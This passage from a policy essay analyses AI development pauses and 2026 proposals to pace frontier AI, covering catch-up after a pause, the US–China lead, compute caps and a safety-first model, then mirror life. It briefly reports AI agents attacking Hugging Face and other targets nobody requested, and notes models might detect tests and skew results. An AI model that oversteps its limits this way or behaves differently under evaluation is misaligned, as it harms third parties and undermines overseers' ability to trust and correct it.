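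MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the first approach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how noisy such comparisons are. Its estimates of yearly progress among models trained with similar amounts of computing range from 0.1 to 1.6 points on the paper's scale of ability, with a median of about 0.4.

Other researchers have tried different measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the falling price of running open-weight models and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new methods in small experiments and extrapolates to large models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a study from 2024.

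| Source | Yearly improvement in methods |
| --- | --- |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | About 2.2 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3 times |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | About 3.5 times |
| Ho | 10 times (80% likely to be between 2 and 50) |
| MIRI | 16 times (median) or 60 times (weighted average) |

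Ho's figure is a best guess that includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Most of the other estimates largely leave out post-training. Ho warns that the guess might change from one day to the next.

MIRI's much higher figures are for catching up with abilities that some model already has. That can be easier than reaching them first, because a follower can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an earlier model's abilities with only 3 per cent of the computing. During a pause there would be no new, stronger models to copy. The highest rates are therefore a better guide to how fast existing abilities spread than to how far the leaders could jump after a pause.

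Spending has also grown quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of 1.4, and the remaining factor of about 3.5 comes mostly from larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports similar growth in spending on computing, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

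### A two-year pause

Suppose that better chips and better methods together triple what a given budget buys each year. A developer that can build a level 1 system today could then build a level 9 system on the same budget after a two-year pause. Without the pause, it would also have reached level 9 after two years, but it would have passed through level 3 on the way.

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at level 20. Without a pause, that happens after 2.7 years. If developers catch up fully after the pause, it happens on the same date, but researchers have had only about nine months to study anything stronger than today's systems. In that case, the pause has probably done more harm than good. If development instead resumes from level 1 at the old speed, level 20 arrives after 4.7 years, so researchers gain two years and still see every intermediate system.

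The outcome depends on how much improvement continues during the pause.

| Yearly improvement during the pause | Size of the jump | Time until level 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 9 times | 2.7 years |
| 2 times | 4 times | 3.5 years |
| 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 4.0 years |
| None | None | 4.7 years |

A pause would probably slow improvement in chips, because AI companies are among the biggest buyers and chip makers would have less reason to invest. It could also slow research on methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a very small run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times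 larger. If this is typical, much of the measured progress in methods came from using more computing power, and progress would slow if training runs stopped growing.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which halving the growth of computing also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In this model, if all computing for AI stopped growing, including the computing used for experiments, methods would stop improving too, so no progress would build up during a pause and cause a larger jump later. The paper acknowledges that tying progress in methods to growth in computing is contestable, since it rules out AI rapidly improving itself without more chips.

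Methods that work better at large scale could also make the jump harder to predict. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a small run but improves it a thousandfold in a huge one. If only small experiments were allowed during a pause, researchers might not discover how good such an algorithm was until the first large run after the pause.

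A ninefold jump also faces practical obstacles. Stein-Perlman expects a very large training run to go better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. New systems also bring in revenue, data and staff, and they speed up research. A developer would go without much of this during a pause.

Catching up fully is even harder if spending doesn't grow during the pause. If methods improve threefold a year, hardware 1.4 times and spending 3.5 times, the combined growth is about 15-fold a year, or 225-fold over two years. If budgets stay flat during a two-year pause while methods and hardware improve as before, the jump is only 18-fold. Developers would then be about eleven months behind where they would have been without the pause, or about eight months behind if methods improved tenfold a year. To catch up at once, they would have to spend more than twelve times as much as before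 the pause, which could be difficult because Epoch AI says that demand for AI chips already exceeds supply.

A limit on speed after the pause would prevent the jump for as long as the limit held. In the simple example, a limit of threefold growth a year delays level 20 until 4.7 years, and a limit of fivefold growth allows it after 3.9 years. But the spare capacity would still exist, so a developer that broke the limit on the first day could go straight to level 9. A limit on computing alone would also not cover improvements in methods, and Gan finds that a late starter can repeat the same path with a smaller share of its computing. Stein-Perlman would prefer safety audits of training runs, or a ceiling that rises gradually, to a ceiling that expires all at once.

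How quickly a company could catch up also affects what it would lose by pausing alone. A company that could catch up quickly would not lose its lead for long, while one that could not would lose its lead but create little overhang. Opponents of a pause therefore cannot consistently argue both that a pause would lead to a dangerous jump and that any company that paused would fall permanently behind.

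Bostrom's consumer-hardware case would require a much longer pause. Suppose training a dangerous system costs $10 billion today, and a hobbyist could spend $10,000. The cost would have to fall by a factor of a million for the hobbyist to train one. With hardware improving 1.4 times a year, that takes between nine and ten years if methods improve threefold a year, and about five if they improve tenfold. Methods that work best in very large runs would help the hobbyist least, so the fall in cost could take longer. Running a finished system takes far less hardware than training it, so a stolen or published model could reach home computers sooner.

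The cost would also fall without a pause, perhaps faster, but a few large developers would then have the dangerous system first. Whether that is better depends on whether they would use their head start to build defences.

### Pauses in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases in which something external, such as a war or a ban, interrupted a technology's steady progress and better inputs then allowed the technology to return to its old trend. The study drew on several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries.

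The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and speeds rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress followed. Even then, speeds did not quite reach the pre-war trend, and progress soon stopped again.

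Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, because progress paused and then fully returned to the trend. But the pause was technical, since the next generation of cables needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress for technical reasons. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops a technology whose inputs are still improving.

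Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry became more efficient during those years, so alcohol might have become suddenly cheaper afterwards. There are no good price data, but people drank less after the ban than before it. This is only weak evidence against a sudden fall in price, because drinking habits may have changed for other reasons.

The cost of building American nuclear plants fell during the 1960s, then rose sharply as safety rules tightened. Supporters of nuclear power think lighter rules could cut costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. They do not expect the millionfold cut that Heninger says would follow if the achievable cost had kept falling at the earlier rate while actual costs rose. But that rate comes from only four years of data, and Heninger agrees that it probably would not have lasted.

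Heninger concludes that AI development would more likely resume at a similar or slower speed, if the ban ended at all. Temporary bans tend to last or to leave stricter rules behind. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar the following year, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Heninger also cites a study of American state referendums in which about 40 per cent of narrowly decided policies were still in force a century later. The other 60 per cent or so ended within a few decades, so an eventual repeal is quite possible. A ban would also drive away investors and, more slowly, researchers, who might not return.

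The study is weaker evidence than its hundreds of graphs suggest. Heninger does not say how many of them contain an external interruption during which the inputs kept improving. If only a few do, one partial success among them would not show that catch-up is rare. A reader also objected that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. In that respect AI resembles the racing car before jet engines were available. But racing cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, while AI companies pay for much of the progress in AI chips.

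Molecular manufacturing made no quick jump when serious work on it finally began. Celera did catch up quickly after its late start on the human genome, because others had kept working on it. A country that paused AI alone might catch up in the same way, but its jump would surprise few people because stronger systems would already exist elsewhere.

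## The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

Pacing means slowing a technology's development, by rule or agreement, without stopping it for good. In 2026 several chief executives of AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees came to support some form of it. They want more time for safety research before AI reaches dangerous levels of ability, and they worry most that a rival will not wait. They are not trying to save money by waiting, since the companies are already spending heavily.

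### The open letter and Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.

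The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it calls for ways to coordinate later, not for a slowdown now. The signatories turned to the government because, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company can risk slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh quote an earlier statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he replied "I think so". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said that such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

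In September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons. Progress had become much faster since about the summer because AI was doing more of the AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and attacked other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

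Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show what can go wrong, so he believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the running example, he claims that safety progress, s, has become much faster.

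He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that those governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

On 30 November Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that people can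 build it safely.

### Four options and two bills

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, had already published more detailed rules in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing to serve customers | Only a stopgap |
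| Minimum shares of computing | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | Auditors need access to check how companies use their computing |
| Lag on research models | Companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old | Auditors must know which models researchers use |
| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month, as judged by outside assessors | Such judgements are subjective |

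They suggest starting with the simplest option and moving towards the risk limit, using only one of the two middle options. Under the second option, companies would have to publish almost all the code and results of their safety research. A company would then gain little by disguising capability research as safety research, because its rivals could read it.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) later turned the second option into a single cap on the share of computing that a company may use to make AI more capable. In their example, before the cap, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing for this purpose and 19 per cent for customers. Independent auditors would check the company's figures.

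The California bill SB 27 combines a cap with a lag. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026, and its rules would apply from April 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. The AI Futures Project advised one of the bill's sponsors and strongly supports it.

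The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes well beyond pacing. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. The act has not become law, and Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

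### How much delay the rules would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from several of these measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) also covers two voluntary steps by Anthropic: a 14-day waiting period that the company is trying out and a six-week delay to one large training run.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
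| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 or 3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |
| Cap of 15% on computing for capability research | About a year |

These are middle values from a model with wide uncertainty. The waiting-period figures assume that companies keep applying the wait to every small improvement. The training delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

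*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that a cap is about as good as a lag or slightly better, and that using both would be best. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag has more effect later, when AI does more of the research.

### Who supports pacing and who opposes it

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down.

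David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded to the November essay with a related charge. Axios reported that he called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. Large companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. That objection is weak against SB 27, which exempts any developer that spends less than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The worry that a limit on everyone's speed would preserve companies' current positions is harder to dismiss. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

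Sacks also thinks that slowing down helps China. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, he said that America would lose the race through regulation and bans on data centres. Amodei shares part of this worry, which is why he combines pacing with export controls on chips.

Other critics think the proposals do too little. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

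In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls a pause a blunder because developers would resume later in a worse position. He finds pacing more promising but says it has no agreed definition, so opponents can misrepresent what its supporters want. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and fears they will adopt a badly designed version if no better one is ready.

### How large the American lead is

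Unlike the government in the running example, a country with a clear lead has almost no chance of being beaten until the lead runs out, so the lead roughly limits how long it can delay.

Estimates of America's lead over China are fairly similar. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, puts it at about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives a slightly higher figure in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures a narrower gap, between open-weight and closed models in hacking tasks.

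| Source | What it compares | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, quoted by Gan | The leading country and its closest rival | 4 to 8 months |
| Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | The United States and China | About 6 months |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | American and Chinese laboratories | 6 to 9 months |
| AISI | Closed and open-weight models, in hacking | 4 to 7 months |

AISI's figure is from July 2026. For most of 2025, the figure was higher, at 6 to 10 months. AISI's December results suggest that the gap has roughly held since July. In three new tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, performed about as well as a model that Anthropic released in June. These tests cover only one ability, and comparisons of released models can miss stronger unreleased ones.

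The AI Futures Project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. That is longer than its estimate of the gap, probably because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Lifland and colleagues point out that these companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and could also steal American methods.

China also has less computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one, while Wang puts it at seven to one. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. At those speeds, a Chinese company would need about 11 months to make the progress an American one made in six, which is close to the estimate of a year.

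A leader that slows down can delay for longer than one that stops. Suppose the rival needs 12 months to reach the leader's present position. If the leader halts, the rival catches up in 12 months. If the leader continues at half the rival's speed, the rival catches up in 24 months, and if the leader matches the rival's speed, the rival never catches up. On Parrack's figures, an American company could match a Chinese company's speed with less than a third of its present research computing.

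Parrack therefore thinks the United States has a large enough lead to pace frontier AI. He adds that haste can also cause delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. But his argument could fail if export controls broke down, or if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not. The lead would also matter little if spies could steal the best models, and Parrack says American companies are not on track to protect themselves from a foreign state.

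Anthropic is more optimistic about the lead, arguing that the United States and its allies could secure one of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls and preventing rivals from copying American models. That forecast depends on new policies, so it is no basis for planning a delay now.

### Gan's model: safety first, then the normal path

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the danger low and to finish before a rival catches up. His model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, a laboratory in the model uses 50 per cent of its computing for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers.

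The numbers come mainly from an example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The deadline allows each level of ability to arrive at most 12 months late. The limit on danger is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 per cent a month for each.

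Safety research accumulates knowledge that reduces every later danger by the same proportion. At the normal rate of work, the danger from a given model halves about every eight months. If all computing goes to safety research, it halves every 2.9 months. The gain is limited because half of the learning needs no extra computing and the rest has diminishing returns.

Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. To reach the limit, the laboratory must halve the danger 5.8 times, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all computing devoted to safety. It has 30 months, the normal 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. So if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the danger limit and the deadline.

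His solution is to do the safety research first. For a year, the laboratory uses all its computing for safety and does not make its AI more capable. Then it develops capabilities on the schedule it would have followed at full speed, a year late. Computing quadruples in that year, so capability research needs only one-eighth of the new total to match half of the old one. The laboratory can use the other seven-eighths for more safety research.

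This policy fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Versions that use less computing leave more for customers but require safety research to be more productive.

| Policy | Productivity needed | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | Breaks the limit | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing to safety | 69% | 8% at that productivity, 2% at the assumed level | 13% |
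| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing to safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% | 108% | 9% at the assumed level, where it breaks the limit | 4.7% |

The 8 per cent in the second row is for the lowest productivity at which the policy works, while the 75 per cent for full speed is for the assumed productivity. Full speed would be even more dangerous at the lower productivity.

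The loss of 13 per cent of services over five years is also harder on customers than it sounds, because they would receive nothing until month 30. The figure is low only because computing is so plentiful afterwards. A company with no customers for two and a half years might not be able to buy more computing. If its computing stood still during the first year and then grew normally, productivity would have to be about 78 per cent instead of 69, according to Gan's formulas. The plan would still work, but it would need funding.

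### What the model leaves out

The inputs are judgements. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's belief that strict safety rules could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Others think the starting risk is much lower. One group of forecasters put the chance that AI takes over by 2100 at 25 per cent, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers range from 5 to 10 per cent.

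The rival appears only as a deadline. When the leader slows down, the rival does not speed up, copy less or agree to slow down too. In practice, American pacing could push the deadline back by giving China less to copy, or bring it forward by encouraging China to try harder.

The model also assumes that what researchers learn from weak AI systems protects fully against strong ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value, the safety-first policy would need more productive research than Gan assumes. If stronger systems also made safety research three times as productive, the best time to start a one-year pause would be nine months into the period, not at the beginning. Bostrom's advice to pause near the end also relies on safety research becoming more productive by then.

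A monthly limit on risk can still allow a high total risk. If each of three companies ran a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every month for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 60 per cent. The safety-first policy has a much lower total risk because it stays far below the monthly limit most of the time.

Gan also tests the kinds of rule that the AI Futures Project proposed, under ten different assumptions about how safety research works.

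| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Pause, with the freed computing used for safety research | Falls by 21 to 68 percentage points |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Lag on research models | Between a fall of 36 points and a rise of 12 |
| Limit on monthly danger | Between a fall of 74 points and a rise of 24 |

A slower path can be more dangerous because people live for longer with each risky model. The lag adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, a lag that used up the one-year lead would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points. If safety research were half as productive as expected, companies would need 25 months to stay within the monthly limit, about twice as long as the lead allows.

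A country that fears any delay could still reduce the danger without using up any of its lead. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers moving computing power from serving customers to safety research, while leaving capability research alone. This would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower.

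### What evidence would justify a delay

How long a delay is worth accepting depends most on how fast safety research works. Gan's formulas give the minimum speed required for each length of lead, assuming the laboratory uses the whole lead for safety research and then gives all its spare computing to safety.

| Delay the lead allows | Danger must halve at least every |
| --- | --- |
| 4 months | 7.8 months |
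| 6 months | 8.8 months |
| 9 months | 10.3 months |
| 12 months | 11.6 months |
| 24 months | 16.7 months |

The halving times apply to the normal amount of safety research on models of a fixed ability. Doubling the usable lead from 6 to 12 months reduces how productive safety research has to be by only about a quarter. Estimates of the lead already agree to within a few months, but nobody knows the halving time even roughly. Better measurements of safety research would therefore be more useful than better estimates of the lead.

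Companies could record how often their models misbehave in a fixed set of tests, before and after a known amount of safety work, and then check whether the same methods still work on the next, stronger model. If serious failures halved in six months and the methods carried over, even a four-month delay would look worthwhile. If companies had to reinvent the methods for each model, an early pause would achieve much less. Such tests measure common failures rather than catastrophes, and a model that could detect the tests might distort the results.

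A short delay can reduce the chance of catastrophe even if it cannot keep the danger below the limit. Suppose a waiting period delayed the most capable AI by four months, all at the start of Gan's period, when delay helps most. With the usual amount of safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 63 per cent. If the computing freed from capability research went to safety research, the chance would fall to about 49 per cent. Amodei's waiting period therefore needs a rule about what companies do while they wait.

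Evidence about the lead should cover how fast China could advance without American models to copy. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its two newest models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. If Chinese progress slowed noticeably after such interruptions, a year of delay would look safer. Otherwise, planners should rely on the lead of about six months that most estimates give. If a leading model were stolen, almost no delay by one country alone would be justified.

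A complete pause is the easiest to verify, and a limit on risk is the hardest. To verify a cap on computing, auditors must be able to tell capability research from safety research. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing. A company that cut its capability research from 64 to 15 per cent of its computing would therefore work at about half its former speed. If it hid another 15 per cent by labelling it safety research, it would work at more than two-thirds of its former speed. Trial audits in which companies deliberately mislabel some of their work would show how much auditors miss.

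Longer delays also need verification between countries, since competitors in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back more readily when they can see each other stop. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not let either country check how the other uses its computing power. Until they can check, the United States can delay only as long as its lead allows, which is less than the several years Lifland wants.

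## Whether the technology has to be built at all

Most arguments for starting early assume that someone will build the technology anyway. Phoenix's 2003 plan for molecular manufacturing began with that premise, and Amodei rejects a full pause in AI partly because he fears what authoritarian states would build. If the premise is wrong, the government in the invented programme can also choose never to start.

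### The completion conjecture

According to the technological completion conjecture, the best-known general form of the premise, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* traces the idea to Bostrom (2009) and later works.

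The conjecture is weaker than the claim that someone will build the technology soon, because it sets no date and the wait could last for centuries. It is also about capabilities rather than particular inventions, so a safer way to do the same thing would satisfy it. But banning one technology would not stop development in general, so if the conjecture is true and the capability is important, the ban will eventually fail unless someone finds a substitute.

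A technology is possible if the laws of physics allow it. It is profitable for someone if at least one group expects to gain more than it would lose by building it, even if other people are harmed. Neither condition guarantees that anyone will build it. For example, most of the countries that could build nuclear weapons have not.

### How sure a government has to be

In the version of the invented programme where a disaster would cost $1 trillion and its probability stays at 5 per cent, the expected loss is $50 billion, which leaves a government that starts today $40 billion worse off on average.

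If the government refuses and a rival builds the technology, the government still faces the $50 billion expected loss, plus the positional loss K. If K is zero, going first is better only if the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to build. If K is $20 billion, the threshold is 57 per cent. A government that believes a rival will probably build the technology may therefore still not have enough reason to start.

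Those thresholds assume that going first stops the rival. If the rival builds its own version regardless, with a separate 5 per cent chance of disaster, the government's programme adds a second danger. With K at $20 billion, the government would lose $87.5 billion on average by building the technology too and $70 billion by refusing, so it should refuse.

Refusing to build may also make the rival less likely to build. Suppose the rival is 90 per cent likely to build if it suspects the government is preparing to, and 50 per cent likely if the government credibly promises not to. With K at $20 billion, the promise cuts the government's expected loss from $63 billion to $35 billion, which is less than it would lose by going first.

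### When the best date is never

A danger that stays high can be a reason never to build the technology, but a high development cost can't, because the cost keeps falling. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the technology's benefit would be $20 billion. Even if development cost nothing, the programme would be worth starting only if the chance of disaster were below 2 per cent. If safety research could bring the chance down to 3 per cent but no further, the programme would never be worth starting.

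The benefit V should include only what the technology adds beyond the best alternative. If a safe method would supply $19 billion of the $20 billion benefit, V is $1 billion, and a 0.1 per cent chance of the $1 trillion disaster cancels it.

Refusing to build the technology can also be best because it keeps others from starting, as in the example of the promise. This reason lasts only as long as the others do not start.

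"Never" here means never, given what is known now. A government that refuses to build the technology keeps the option of building it later if researchers find a way to remove the danger.

### A ban on something that keeps getting cheaper

Suppose five groups can afford to build a banned technology today, and their number grows as fast as the price falls. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of secretly breaking the ban. The table gives the chance that at least one has done so.

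| Years since the ban began | Price stays the same | Price falls 7.5% a year | Price falls 15% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| 20 | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| 30 | 14% | 43% | 95% |

A ban lasts longer if it also slows the fall in price, for example by restricting components that only the dangerous project needs. It can do little to stop computers and laboratory instruments from getting cheaper, because they are in demand for so many other uses. The proposed American ban on superintelligence would face a much faster fall in price than any in the table.

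An agreement not to build the technology may be easiest to reach while it is expensive, because few groups have to agree and none has a finished product to give up. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) contrasts this with atomic energy. When six countries resolved in January 1946 to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, the United States had already used the bomb, and many countries did not want to rule out building their own.

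### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

Some scientists used to want to build mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a meeting in February 2019 where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, recalls that no specialist in immunology or infectious disease attended. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the foundation made two grants that year, worth nearly $4 million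 in total, towards designing and building mirror cells.

By 2022 two other scientists, Kevin Esvelt and David Relman, were worried enough to ask experts to look for flaws in the argument that mirror organisms would be dangerous. Over the next two years a growing group, including a recipient of one of the 2019 grants, tried and failed to disprove the idea that these organisms would be catastrophic.

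In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). It argues that mirror bacteria would probably escape many immune defences, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Many of the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check would also fail to attack them. The paper gives no probability of disaster, but it says that the group could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, and that most of its members had been sceptical at first.

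The group judged that the ability to make mirror life was at least ten years away and would require large investments and major technical advances. One member, Drew Endy, told Stanford University (2024) that an attempt would cost about $500 million. Two others gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. Cuéllar and colleagues think a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror life sooner. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and easier to create, so more groups might try.

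Adamala and colleagues recommend against creating mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They want authorities to forbid research aimed at creating them and funders to refuse to pay for it. They would not restrict most work on individual mirror molecules, because such molecules cannot reproduce and some may be useful as longer-lasting medicines.

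Mirror bacteria come close to meeting every condition for never building a technology. The group expects that safeguards could fail or that someone could remove them, and that no defence could reach every ecosystem, so waiting may not make building the bacteria much safer. Their most obvious use would be making mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. K also looks small, because the bacteria would be a poor weapon if they infected their owner's own population.

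*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that some governments might believe they could control a mirror-life weapon. It still advises the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if the country suspects others of doing so. This is the right policy for any technology when each builder adds to the danger and gains little from owning it.

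The warning about mirror life also bears on whether a technology will inevitably be built. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* says the technical report behind the warning predicted that ordinary, well-meant research would eventually lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. People have since raised them, and the article reports that nobody is known to be still trying to build mirror life.

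### Objections to the warning

David Perrin, a biochemist, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that the evidence that mirror organisms would evade the immune system is not strong. Short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and he thinks several common antibiotics would still work. He expects mirror organisms to be less dangerous than drug-resistant germs. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist quoted by Ornes, puts them at "position 382" on a list of threats to humanity, though he wants more research because so much is unknown.

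Even if these critics are mostly right, the case for building mirror bacteria remains weak because the benefit is so small. Suppose the bacteria would be worth $1 billion more than existing ways of making the same molecules, and a disaster would cost $10 trillion, less than a tenth of the world's yearly output. A 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster would then cancel the benefit. The critics would have to show that the danger is negligible, and their evidence falls well short of that.

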